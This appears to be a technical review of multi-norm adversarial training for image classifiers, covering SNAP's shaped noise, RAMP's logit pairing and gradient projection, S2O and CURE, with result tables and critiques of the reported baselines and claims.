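MNG-AC still needs L1 attacks during training. Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, replaced them with noise. Their method, shaped noise augmented processing (SNAP), puts a noise layer in front of the network:

    output  =  f_θ( x + n ),    where    n_j  =  σ_j × u_j

Each u_j is a random number from a Laplace distribution with variance 1, and σ_j sets the noise level for input value j. These levels are the same for every image, so SNAP has only 3,072 noise parameters on CIFAR-10, one for each colour value of each pixel. Unlike MNG-AC, SNAP keeps adding noise after training, and it averages over several draws to make the final prediction.

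Any L-infinity training method can train the network behind the noise layer. Every ten epochs, the trainer also updates the noise levels:

1. take a random fifth of the training images and find an L2 perturbation η for each;
2. calculate r_j, the root mean square of the perturbations' changes to input value j;
3. divide a fixed noise budget P in proportion to these sizes:

        σ_j²  =  P × r_j / (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_d)

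If the L2 attack typically changes one value four times as much as another, the first gets four times the noise variance, or twice the standard deviation. L-infinity perturbations would not be useful for setting these variances because they change almost every value by the same amount, and Patil and colleagues found L1 perturbations too sparse to shape the noise well.

The noise is much stronger than the attacks. With the budget of 160 that Patil and colleagues used for ten-step PGD training, its standard deviation averages about 0.23 per value, seven times the L-infinity radius. Over the range they tested, increasing the budget raised L1 accuracy from 31% to 47% but lowered clean accuracy by about five points.

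Patil and colleagues report that training takes about 10% longer. Counting passes gives a similar figure. Ten epochs of ten-step training take 110 pairs of passes per image. The noise update uses ten attack steps, with four noise draws each, on a fifth of the images. This averages 8 pairs per image, or 7% more. The same update adds 40% to single-step training, which takes only 20 pairs per image in ten epochs.

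### The curvature argument

Patil and colleagues designed SNAP around the hypothesis that the flatter the boundary between classes is near an image, the more similar the directions of the most damaging L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations should be. Training on one norm can then help with the others. Adversarial training is known to flatten the boundary, and adding noise to the L-infinity perturbations during training could cover the differences that remain.

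To test the hypothesis, they compared two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one trained with TRADES on L-infinity attacks. For each network, they:

1. found perturbations of every image in all three norms;
2. used singular value decomposition to find a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the L2 perturbations each accounts for;
3. measured how much of each type of perturbation lay along each direction.

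For the ordinary network, the L1 and L-infinity perturbations were spread over almost all of the roughly 3,000 directions. For the TRADES network, all three types of perturbation were concentrated in the first 250 directions, beyond which the average squared component was less than 10% of its maximum. Adding SNAP to TRADES reduced that number to 130.

This supports the hypothesis only indirectly. Patil and colleagues pooled the perturbations of all the images, and two perturbations of the same image can lie in the same 250-dimensional space and still be perpendicular. They also didn't measure curvature in this experiment. Sharing a small space is not enough for robustness, since TRADES without SNAP had only 19.8% accuracy under L1 attacks.

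Results with different noise distributions suggest a simpler explanation for much of the L1 gain. L1 attacks change a few values by a lot, and Laplace noise does this more often than Gaussian or uniform noise of the same variance. With the budget of 160 spread evenly, about 139 of the 3,072 values would change by more than 0.5 under Laplace noise, 87 under Gaussian noise and none under uniform noise. L1 accuracy follows the same order:

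| L-infinity training with PGD | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.6 | 48.8 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Uniform noise | 85.1 | 42.7 | 28.6 | 26.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.7 | 45.7 | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| Laplace noise | 83.0 | 44.8 | 40.1 | 35.6 |

Patil and colleagues also rotated the noise so that each random number affected many pixels. This made large changes to single values rarer, and L1 accuracy fell to between 27.8% and 29.8% for all three distributions. They had to reduce the noise budget from 160 to 60 to preserve clean accuracy, which may explain some of the drop.

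Learning the noise levels mainly improves clean accuracy. At a union accuracy of about 38%, shaped Laplace noise gave about four percentage points more clean accuracy than Laplace noise with the same level everywhere.

### SNAP's results

Patil and colleagues added SNAP to four L-infinity training methods. FreeAdv reuses each gradient to change both the image and the weights, and FastAdv uses a single-step attack. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at essentially the standard radii, first without and then with SNAP.

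| Base training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.6 → 83.0 | 48.8 → 44.8 | 62.3 → 68.6 | 15.0 → 40.1 | 15.0 → 35.6 | 354 → 403 |
| TRADES | 82.1 → 80.9 | 50.2 → 45.2 | 59.6 → 66.9 | 19.8 → 46.6 | 19.7 → 41.2 | 516 → 566 |
| FreeAdv | 81.7 → 83.5 | 46.1 → 39.7 | 59.0 → 66.2 | 15.0 → 34.3 | 15.0 → 29.6 | 66 → 88 |
| FastAdv | 85.7 → 84.2 | 46.2 → 40.4 | 60.0 → 67.9 | 13.2 → 36.6 | 13.2 → 30.8 | 47 → 69 |

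SNAP raises union accuracy by 14.6 to 21.5 points, far more than the variation of less than one point between runs. It adds 10% to training time for TRADES and 14% for PGD, but 33% for FreeAdv and 47% for FastAdv. Even so, FastAdv with SNAP takes little more than an hour.

SNAP also made training on ImageNet practical. The test radii were eps_1 = 72, eps_2 = 2 and eps_inf = 2/255.

| Network, trained with FreeAdv | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Hours |
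|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61.7 → 66.8 | 47.8 → 46.1 | 19.9 → 37.8 | 14.8 → 37.4 | 12.6 → 32.4 | 60 → 63 |
| ResNet-101 | 65.4 → 69.7 | 51.8 → 50.3 | 22.8 → 41.1 | 18.8 → 40.2 | 16.1 → 35.4 | 95 → 98 |

Patil and colleagues, like Croce and Hein, present their results as the first of this kind on ImageNet. Their union accuracies are higher than the 21.7% to 23.1% that Croce and Hein got from ResNet-50s with E-AT, but Croce and Hein used an L-infinity radius twice as large and an L1 radius more than three times as large.

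Patil and colleagues conclude that SNAP gives the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for any training time up to 12 hours, but this conclusion depends on weak baselines. Their ten-step MSD reached 33.3%, while Croce and Hein's reached 43.9% on the same type of network under stronger attacks, though with 80 epochs instead of 50. E-AT reached 42.4% under those attacks with about as much compute as single-norm training. TRADES with SNAP reached 41.2%, but only under plain PGD. The L1 version of that attack had overestimated the released MSD network's accuracy by 6.5 points. A similar drop would leave SNAP with an L1 accuracy of about 40%, and its union accuracy couldn't be higher.

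There is no good direct comparison between SNAP and MNG-AC. Patil and colleagues compared their results with figures from an early version of the MNG-AC paper and found SNAP 4.5 points ahead under L1 attacks at radius 8. But Madaan and colleagues later told Croce and Hein that an L1 result listed at about that radius had used a radius of 12. If the same error affected the figure Patil and colleagues used, MNG-AC was tested against much larger perturbations than SNAP.

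Some recent work does not use learned noise. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) trains on L-infinity and L1 perturbations by drawing one norm per batch and running APGD. The main comparison in *Robust CurveMoE* includes MSD but not MNG-AC or SNAP.

### Attacking a network that adds noise

MNG-AC uses noise only in training, so ordinary attacks can test the finished classifier. SNAP needs more careful testing because the network adds new noise each time it runs. A gradient from one run partly reflects that run's noise, so an attack that follows it may fail even if a harmful perturbation exists, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

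Patil and colleagues therefore gave the attacker full knowledge of the noise levels and calculated gradients through the noise layer. At every attack step, they averaged the network's class scores over eight noise draws before taking the gradient. Averaging over eight independent draws reduces random variation by a factor of about 2.8.

Drawing noise eight times per attack step makes evaluation slow. The CIFAR-10 attacks used 100 steps and ten restarts, so attacking 1,000 images in three norms takes 24 million pairs of forward and backward passes. That is about as much computation as 44 epochs of ten-step training on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.5 epochs for the same attacks on a network without noise.

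Their further checks found no sign that the noise was hiding weaknesses. Raising the number of attack steps from 100 to 500 hardly changed accuracy. Against L2 perturbations, TRADES with SNAP kept 65.8% accuracy under a gradient attack, 67.0% under Boundary Attack and 72.7% under Square Attack. Boundary Attack and Square Attack don't use gradients, and both were weaker than the gradient attack, which suggests that the gradients weren't misleading.

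However, the gradient-free tests covered only L2, while SNAP's largest gains are in L1. Patil and colleagues also report no attacks with more than eight draws per step. A stricter test would use the L1 version of APGD and Square Attack and increase the number of draws until accuracy stops falling.

The number of draws matters less for ordinary predictions. TRADES with SNAP reached 80.1% clean accuracy with one draw and 80.9% with eight or sixteen, so a user can run the network once per image and lose less than a point of clean accuracy. Patil and colleagues don't report robust accuracy for single-draw predictions.

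## RAMP: pairing outputs across attacks and reusing ordinary training

SNAP avoids L1 attacks by training with noise. RAMP, by Jiang and Singh, runs both an L1 and an L-infinity attack on every image and tries to get more robustness out of them. It adds a loss term that pairs the network's outputs under the two attacks, and mixes updates from ordinary training on clean images into the weights.

At the standard CIFAR-10 radii, RAMP matches MAX's union accuracy in 28% less time but takes twice as long as E-AT. RAMP is faster than MAX because, like E-AT, it leaves out L2 attacks.

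### Losing L-infinity robustness in one epoch

Jiang and Singh developed RAMP after observing that a network already robust to L-infinity attacks lost much of its L-infinity accuracy on the training images when they fine-tuned it for one epoch, either on L1 attacks alone or with E-AT. Fine-tuning with RAMP preserved more of that accuracy, and union accuracy after the epoch was 14% higher than with E-AT and 28% higher than with L1 attacks alone.

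Some of this loss is expected with E-AT, because its sampling rule gives nearly two thirds of the early batches to L1, where such a network is weakest. The gap also shrinks quickly, and after three epochs RAMP leads E-AT by less than one point of union accuracy on test images.

### The pairing loss

For each batch, the trainer:

1. runs APGD for ten steps in the L-infinity ball and ten steps in the L1 ball, which gives two attacked copies of every image;
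2. runs the network on both copies to get the class probabilities p_inf and p_1;
3. takes the higher of the two cross-entropy losses for each image and averages these over the batch, which gives L_max;
4. selects the images that the network still classifies correctly under the L-infinity attack;
5. averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two outputs over the selected images only, which gives L_KL;
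6. updates the weights to lower the total.

The formulas are

    KL(p_inf ‖ p_1)  =  Σ over classes c of   p_inf(c) × log( p_inf(c) / p_1(c) )

    total loss  =  L_max  +  λ × L_KL

L_max is the MAX loss without L2. Jiang and Singh call the other term logit pairing, after an older technique that pairs clean images with their attacked versions. Logits are a network's raw class scores, but the pairing term compares probabilities.

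Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, and a batch contains two images of class A. The attack columns list the probabilities of A, B and C in that order.

| Image | Under the L-infinity attack | Under the L1 attack | Higher cross-entropy | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 1.61 (L1) | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.20 (L-infinity) | none |

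L_max is the average of 1.61 and 1.20, or 1.41. L_KL is 0.405, because the model still classifies only image 1 correctly under the L-infinity attack. With λ = 2, the total loss is 2.22.

For image 1, the KL term pulls the wrong L1 output towards the correct L-infinity output. For image 2, the L-infinity output is wrong, so the same pull would train the network to copy a mistake.

Cross-entropy already pushes image 1 towards class A. The KL term adds to that push, and the term is largest for images that the model classifies correctly under the L-infinity attack but gets badly wrong under L1. These are the right images to work on because they count towards L-infinity accuracy but not towards union accuracy.

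The network could also lower the KL term by becoming less confident under the L-infinity attack, which would defeat the term's purpose. Treating p_inf as a constant when calculating the gradient can prevent this, but it is unclear from the published formulas whether RAMP does so.

The choice of measure for the difference between the outputs seems to matter little. In three-epoch fine-tuning of a ResNet-18 with λ = 1.5, Jiang and Singh got a union accuracy of 43.1% with the KL divergence, 43.5% with the mean squared difference and 42.9% with cosine similarity. Raising λ lowers clean accuracy, so they used 0.5 for fine-tuning and mostly 2 for training from scratch.

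### Mixing in updates from ordinary training

RAMP's other technique, gradient projection, is for training from scratch. Ordinary training on clean images is cheap and gives high clean accuracy, and some of what it teaches may also help against attacks. In every epoch, the trainer:

1. saves a copy of the current weights;
2. trains one copy for an epoch on clean images and calls the change in its weights g_n;
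3. trains another copy for an epoch with the pairing loss and calls the change g_a;
4. compares the two changes separately in each layer of the network;
5. keeps part of g_n in the layers where the changes point in similar directions, and drops it elsewhere.

The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between the two changes:

    cos  =  (g_n · g_a) / (‖g_n‖ × ‖g_a‖)

    g_p  =  cos × g_n    if cos > 0,    otherwise 0

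    new weights  =  old weights  +  β × g_p  +  (1 − β) × g_a

Jiang and Singh set β to 0.5. They tested the technique by itself with a ResNet-18 trained only on L-infinity attacks. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.4% to 48.3%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.2% to 84.5%. The extra epoch of ordinary training took 6 seconds, the adversarial epoch took 78 seconds, and the projection took 0.04 seconds.

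The appendix defines the projection differently:

    g_p  =  cos × (‖g_a‖ / ‖g_n‖) × g_n

The appendix's formula is the standard projection of g_a onto g_n. It agrees with the main text's formula only if both changes have the same length. For example, suppose ordinary training changes a layer's two weights by (4, 0) and adversarial training changes them by (1, 1). The cosine is 0.71. The main text's formula gives g_p = (2.83, 0) and a final change of (1.91, 0.5), while the appendix's gives g_p = (1, 0) and a final change of (1, 0.5). The main text's formula gives ordinary training more influence whenever ordinary training changes the weights more than adversarial training does.

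Part of the benefit may come from weight averaging rather than from ordinary training. With β = 0.5, the trainer applies only half of the adversarial change. In a layer where that change conflicts with the one from ordinary training, the new weights lie halfway between the old weights and the adversarially trained ones. This is a form of weight averaging, which by itself raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about six points in Pan and Yao's experiments. A run that halves the adversarial change and adds nothing from ordinary training would separate the two effects.

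### The theory predicts a tiny gain

Jiang and Singh also give a theoretical reason to expect gradient projection to help. An ideal trainer would follow the adversarial gradient averaged over all possible images, but a real one has only a finite training set. They estimate how far each method's update is from the ideal gradient, using squared distance:

    error without projection  −  error with projection
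        ≈   β (2 − β) × V   −   β² × τ² × B

V is the average squared error of the adversarial gradient measured on the training set. B is the squared distance between the ideal gradient and the ordinary one. τ is the sine of the angle between the ordinary gradient and the vector from it to the ideal gradient. With β = 0.5, the coefficients are 0.75 for V and 0.25 for τ² × B.

At epoch 5 of training a ResNet-18, V was 4.6 × 10⁻⁸, B was 0.0007 and τ was 0.0071, which gives a difference of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. By epoch 60 the difference had fallen to 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. It was positive at every epoch checked and was about half of V.

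In absolute terms, though, the gain is negligible. The theory guarantees that one weight update lowers the loss by at least

    (learning rate / 2)  ×  ( squared length of the ideal gradient  −  error )

At a learning rate of 0.05, reducing the error by 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ improves this guarantee by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per update. An 80-epoch run has about 31,000 updates, so even if the epoch-5 value held throughout, the total improvement would be 0.00002, while cross-entropy losses in adversarial training are around 1.

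The theory therefore can't explain a gain of almost one percentage point. It also covers the appendix's version of the projection, in the limit of an infinitely large network.

### Which two norms to pair

RAMP attacks each image in two norms and leaves one out. In the preprint, Jiang and Singh calculate the volume of each Lp ball and keep the two largest, reasoning that a larger ball gives the attacker more room to search. They report that this selects L1 and L-infinity at the standard CIFAR-10 radii.

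It doesn't. The volumes of the balls in d dimensions are

    L-infinity:   (2 × eps_inf)^d
    L2:           π^(d/2) × eps_2^d / (d/2)!
    L1:           (2 × eps_1)^d / d!

For d = 3,072, the volumes are too small to write out, so the table gives their base-10 logarithms. A value of −3,694 means a volume of 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴.

| eps_1, eps_2, eps_inf | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Two largest | Pair reported | Hull radius |
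|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0.5, 8/255 | −3,694 | −4,390 | −5,141 | L-infinity, L2 | L-infinity, L1 | 0.61 |
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | −5,543 | −4,390 | −5,141 | L2, L1 | L2, L1 | 0.31 |
| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | −3,694 | −2,925 | −5,141 | L2, L-infinity | L2, L-infinity | 0.61 |

The rule gives the reported pair at the two non-standard settings but not at the standard one, where the L1 ball has by far the smallest volume. An L1 ball has long, thin spikes along each axis and hardly any volume elsewhere. An attack that changes a few pixels by a lot stays within those spikes, so volume is a poor measure of how dangerous the L1 ball is.

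Comparing eps_2 with the hull radius works better than the volume rule. At the standard radii, eps_2 is 0.5 and the hull radius is 0.61, which supports leaving L2 out. In the other two rows, eps_2 exceeds the hull radius, which is a reason to keep L2. With eps_1 = 12 and eps_inf = 8/255, the volume rule would drop L2 only if eps_2 were below about 0.28, so the two rules disagree for any eps_2 between 0.28 and 0.61.

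In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Jiang and Singh replaced the volume rule. They compare networks that were each trained against attacks in a single norm, and choose the two norms whose networks are least robust to those attacks. Croce and Hein's ResNet-18s had accuracies under attack of 48.1% for L-infinity, 59.5% for L1 and 68.7% for L2, so the rule selects L-infinity and L1.

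The new rule takes a lot of computation for anyone who doesn't already have such networks. By Croce and Hein's timings, training all three takes 499 seconds per epoch, compared with 466 for MAX. Computing the hull radius takes one line of arithmetic, but the trainer can use it only to judge whether L2 is likely to be redundant, not to choose which norm to drop if L2 has to stay.

### Training from scratch

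The table shows ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 at the standard radii. The accuracies for MAX and E-AT come from Croce and Hein, and E-AT here uses an even draw. Jiang and Singh measured all the times on one A100 graphics card.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 82.2 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 53.6 | 42.4 ± 0.6 | 78 |
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 ± 0.7 | 219 |
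| RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1 | 45.5 | 66.6 | 48.4 | 44.0 ± 0.2 | 157 |
| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 ± 0.6 | 157 |

With λ = 5, RAMP leads MAX by 0.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. The benefit is clearer at λ = 2, where RAMP matches MAX's union accuracy and has 1.7 points more clean accuracy. RAMP's union accuracy is about two points higher than E-AT's, but it takes twice as long to train.

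The times match a count of forward-backward passes. RAMP needs 20 for the two attacks, two for the weight update on both attacked copies and one for ordinary training, 23 in total. E-AT needs 11 and MAX needs 31. MAX without L2 would need only 21, making it slightly faster than RAMP. It would also be the fairest baseline, because it differs from RAMP only in lacking the pairing loss and the projection.

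MSD also comes close to RAMP. In Croce and Hein's tests, it reached 43.9% accuracy on the union and took 66% as long to train as MAX on ResNet-18. RAMP takes 72% as long as MAX on that network. On WideResNet-28-10, MSD and RAMP both take 63% as long. RAMP may be slightly more accurate than MSD, but it isn't faster.

On that larger network, whether RAMP beats E-AT depends on whose E-AT result is used. Jiang and Singh trained E-AT with their own code and got a union accuracy of 44.0%, while RAMP reached 45.8% with the same TRADES loss. Croce and Hein had reported 46.4% for E-AT and 47.4% for MAX, both higher than RAMP's result.

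### Fine-tuning

Jiang and Singh also fine-tuned L-infinity-robust networks with the pairing loss, for three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. The table gives accuracies from their own runs of E-AT and RAMP.

| Network | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.3, 84.3 | 46.5, 47.0 | 45.3, 46.5 | 41.6, 43.3 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 87.8, 87.1 | 49.0, 49.7 | 49.8, 50.4 | 45.1, 46.9 |
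| WideResNet-28-10 (a) | 89.3, 89.2 | 51.8, 55.9 | 53.3, 55.7 | 47.9, 52.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (b) | 89.8, 89.4 | 54.4, 55.9 | 56.0, 56.0 | 50.5, 52.9 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 89.6, 90.6 | 54.4, 54.7 | 58.0, 57.9 | 51.6, 53.3 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 58.2, 55.6 | 26.9, 25.1 | 18.8, 22.4 | 17.8, 20.9 |
| XCiT-S (ImageNet) | 68.4, 66.0 | 38.1, 35.7 | 23.8, 30.0 | 23.4, 29.1 |

RAMP has the higher union accuracy on all seven networks. On CIFAR-10 the lead is 1.7 to 2.4 points, except on WideResNet-28-10 (a), where it is 4.8 points. That result needs caution because, after RAMP, the two WideResNet-28-10s have exactly the same L-infinity accuracy (55.9%) and L2 accuracy (74.7%), even though they started from different networks. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

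With RAMP, the smallest and largest networks both gained 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, so these results don't support Jiang and Singh's claim that RAMP helps more as networks get larger.

RAMP's ImageNet leads over E-AT are probably overstated, because E-AT scored much lower here than in Croce and Hein's own tests, where it reached 26.7% on XCiT-S and 21.7% on a ResNet-50. Against those figures, RAMP would lead by 2.4 points on XCiT-S and trail by 0.8 on ResNet-50.

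The learning rate may explain the difference. Jiang and Singh list a rate of 0.005 for ResNet-50 and 0.0001 for XCiT-S, half and a fifth of the rates Croce and Hein used. A network that starts with almost no L1 robustness would gain less of it in one epoch at a lower rate. On both networks, E-AT's L1 accuracy was about five points lower than in the original tests. RAMP attacks every image in L1, so a low rate may hurt it less.

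RAMP also does more computation per epoch, so E-AT should get more epochs in a fair comparison. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned the L-infinity-robust ResNet-18 for longer and compared the results with Croce and Hein's.

| Epochs | E-AT union | RAMP union | RAMP clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 81.5 |
| 5 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 81.7 |
| 7 | 42.6 | 43.8 | 82.1 |
| 10 | 42.8 | 44.6 | 82.5 |
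| 15 | 43.2 | 44.9 | 83.0 |

Three epochs of RAMP take about as long as six of E-AT and do no better, so E-AT is just as good for a very short run. Five epochs of RAMP take about as long as ten of E-AT and reach 43.6% against 42.8%. With more time, E-AT levels off at about 43% while RAMP keeps improving.

The 15-epoch result is higher than the 44.0% MAX reaches when trained from scratch, and clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher. Those 15 epochs take under 40 minutes, at about 150 seconds each, while 80 epochs of MAX take almost five hours on the same graphics card. This is the best ResNet-18 result for someone who already has an L-infinity-robust network, though it needs repeating to measure how much it varies between runs.

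RAMP's accuracy still depends on the starting network. After three epochs, its union accuracy was 42.9% when training started from an L-infinity-robust ResNet-18, 41.5% from an L1-robust one and 39.4% from an L2-robust one. E-AT also reached 39.4% from an L2-robust network.

RAMP saves less time over MAX on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 epoch took 4.3 hours with E-AT, 9.7 with RAMP and 11.6 with MAX. The L2 attack that RAMP leaves out has only five steps on ImageNet, while the L1 attack has fifteen.

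### Other radii

Jiang and Singh compared RAMP with E-AT on ResNet-18 at twelve non-standard sets of radii. RAMP had the higher union accuracy every time, both when training from scratch and when fine-tuning. The table shows eight of the settings.

| eps_inf | eps_1 | eps_2 | E-AT from scratch | RAMP from scratch | E-AT fine-tuned | RAMP fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 12 | 0.5 | 55.4 | 59.1 | 57.9 | 60.1 |
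| 4/255 | 12 | 0.5 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 58.1 |
| 12/255 | 12 | 0.5 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 30.0 | 31.9 |
| 16/255 | 12 | 0.5 | 18.7 | 25.0 | 20.5 | 23.8 |
| 8/255 | 6 | 0.5 | 42.8 | 46.0 | 45.0 | 46.4 |
| 8/255 | 18 | 0.5 | 38.0 | 41.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 8/255 | 12 | 1.0 | 40.3 | 44.1 | 40.2 | 42.9 |
| 8/255 | 12 | 1.5 | 25.5 | 37.1 | 31.5 | 36.9 |

When training from scratch, RAMP's lead is usually three to five points, about twice its lead at the standard radii. Part of the difference comes from weaker E-AT results. E-AT doesn't use eps_2 in training, yet its union accuracy was only 40.5% at both eps_2 = 0.25 and eps_2 = 0.75, compared with 42.4% for Croce and Hein's E-AT networks at the standard radii.

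RAMP's biggest lead over E-AT, 11.6 points, is at eps_2 = 1.5, where E-AT fails because it never trains on L2, while RAMP pairs L2 with L-infinity. But RAMP's clean accuracy there is 74.4%, nine points below E-AT's, and MAX's union accuracy is almost as high as RAMP's, at 35.6%. When trained from scratch, RAMP had lower clean accuracy than E-AT at every setting, though usually by only one or two points.

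Jiang and Singh compared RAMP with MAX at two of these settings. When they trained models from scratch, RAMP's robust accuracy was 2.7 points higher at eps_inf = 2/255 and 1.5 points higher at eps_2 = 1.5. When they fine-tuned, it was only 0.1 and 0.3 points higher. So fine-tuning with RAMP takes less time than with MAX but gives about the same robust accuracy.

The result at eps_inf = 4/255 is another reason to doubt the volume rule. The rule would pair L-infinity with L2 and leave out L1, the norm on which both E-AT and RAMP have their lowest accuracy. RAMP's L1 accuracy was 58.5%, compared with 54.6% for E-AT, so RAMP probably trained on L1 attacks.

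### Could the pairing loss hide gradients?

A loss that rewards similar outputs under different attacks can decrease because the network has become flat around the perturbations that APGD finds in training, even if it is no more robust to others. Gradient attacks would then have no useful direction to follow, so testing with them would overestimate the network's robustness.

Jiang and Singh measured robustness with AutoAttack, which is a fairly good safeguard against overestimating it. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients alone wouldn't protect a network from it. One of AutoAttack's two APGD versions also maximises a different loss from the cross-entropy used in training.

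However, a single AutoAttack score doesn't show which of its attacks fooled the network. Listing accuracy under Square Attack separately, as Sriramanan and colleagues did for NCAT, would help show whether RAMP's gradients are misleading. Raising the radii until accuracy reaches zero would also help.

A test with another gradient-free attack, which searches at random for up to nine pixels to change, gives a little more evidence. On WideResNet-28-10, RAMP kept 55.5% accuracy, about the same as MAX (56.2%) and slightly less than E-AT (58.5%). On ResNet-18, RAMP (56.8%) and E-AT (58.5%) were again close, but MAX reached 70.8%. That result looks like an outlier, because MAX's L1 accuracy is about the same as RAMP's and below E-AT's.

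### Unseen attacks and natural corruptions

Training on Lp attacks can also help against changes that don't fit in any Lp ball. Jiang and Singh tested this on CIFAR-10 with six attacks that none of the networks had trained on: the nine-pixel attack, artificial fog, artificial snow, Gabor noise (a striped pattern), elastic distortion and changes to the image's JPEG encoding. They also measured accuracy on common corruptions such as noise, blur and bad weather, which aren't designed to fool the network.

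| Training | Network | Corruptions | Snow attack | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 only | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.2 | 22.9 | 12.8 |
| L2 only | WideResNet-28-10 | 77.2 | 26.1 | 16.2 |
| L-infinity only | WideResNet-28-10 | 73.4 | 32.9 | 19.1 |
| E-AT | WideResNet-28-10 | 71.5 | 35.3 | 21.9 |
| MAX | WideResNet-28-10 | 71.0 | 35.4 | 24.4 |
| RAMP | WideResNet-28-10 | 75.5 | 40.2 | 26.1 |
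| E-AT | ResNet-18 | 73.8 | 30.8 | 18.8 |
| MAX | ResNet-18 | 75.1 | 34.4 | 20.6 |
| RAMP | ResNet-18 | 74.3 | 40.5 | 25.9 |

RAMP classifies the most images correctly under all six attacks, beating MAX by 1.7 points on WideResNet-28-10 and 5.3 on ResNet-18. Much of this lead seems to come from the snow attack, where RAMP beats MAX by five to six points. Average accuracy over the six attacks is much closer, at 50.9% for RAMP, 49.6% for MAX and 49.4% for E-AT on WideResNet-28-10.

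Jiang and Singh say RAMP has superior "universal robustness", but on corruptions it did worse than networks trained only on L1 or L2 attacks and, on ResNet-18, worse than MAX. A compressed network designed for natural corruptions reached 91.1%, but it classified no images correctly under all six attacks. Someone who cares only about natural corruptions has little reason to train against several norms.

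### Adding S2O to RAMP

RAMP changes the loss and the updates, so other improvements to adversarial training can be combined with it. Jin and colleagues added S2O, a penalty on correlated weights. They derive it from a bound on how much worse a network under attack can do on new images than on training images. One term in the bound grows with the correlations between weights.

Estimating those correlations directly would take too much computation. S2O instead measures how strongly the outputs of the last layer's units rise and fall together across a batch. It computes this measure on both clean and attacked images and adds it to the training loss with a weight α.

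| eps_1, eps_2, eps_inf | Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | RAMP | 86.3 | 73.3 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | RAMP with S2O | 87.1 | 73.6 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | RAMP | 74.4 | 43.4 | 37.2 | 51.1 | 37.1 |
| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | RAMP with S2O | 74.9 | 43.4 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 37.5 |

The union gains of 0.8 and 0.4 points are about as large as the usual variation between runs. Clean accuracy also rises at both settings, so S2O at least doesn't seem to improve robustness by lowering clean accuracy. Jin and colleagues give no result at the standard radii. In single-norm training, S2O made each epoch about 20% longer (368 seconds instead of 309).

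The penalty used in the RAMP experiments, α = 0.3, may also have been too strong. When Jin and colleagues tried different values in ordinary L-infinity training, α = 0.3 raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 52.8% to 54.2% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 47.1% to 46.5%. With α = 0.05, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 48.5%.

### The same ideas in certified training

In CURE (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), Jiang and colleagues applied both of RAMP's techniques to certified training. CURE trains only on L2 and L-infinity perturbations.

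CURE uses interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on every unit's output over a box of perturbed images, one layer at a time. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bounds for all the other classes, no perturbation in the box can change the answer. Training usually covers only a small box around an attacked image, so a separate verifier has to certify the finished network.

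The basic version, CURE-Max, trains on whichever norm gives the higher loss on these limits. Two additions turn it into CURE-Scratch:

- **Bound alignment** corresponds to RAMP's pairing loss. The trainer calculates the gap between each class's upper limit and the correct class's lower limit, once for L2 and once for L-infinity. It converts both sets of gaps to probabilities and penalises the KL divergence between them. As in RAMP, the penalty applies only to images that already pass in one of the norms.
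- **Gradient projection** mixes in updates from ordinary training with the formula from RAMP's main text. It starts once the radii have reached their full size.

The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with eps_1 = 1, eps_2 = 0.5 and eps_inf = 8/255. CURE-Random splits each batch in half and uses one norm for each half.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
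|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| L2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| CURE-Random | 53.0 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 24.0 |
| CURE-Max | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| CURE-Max with bound alignment | 50.2 | 33.8 | 25.4 | 27.9 | 23.6 |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

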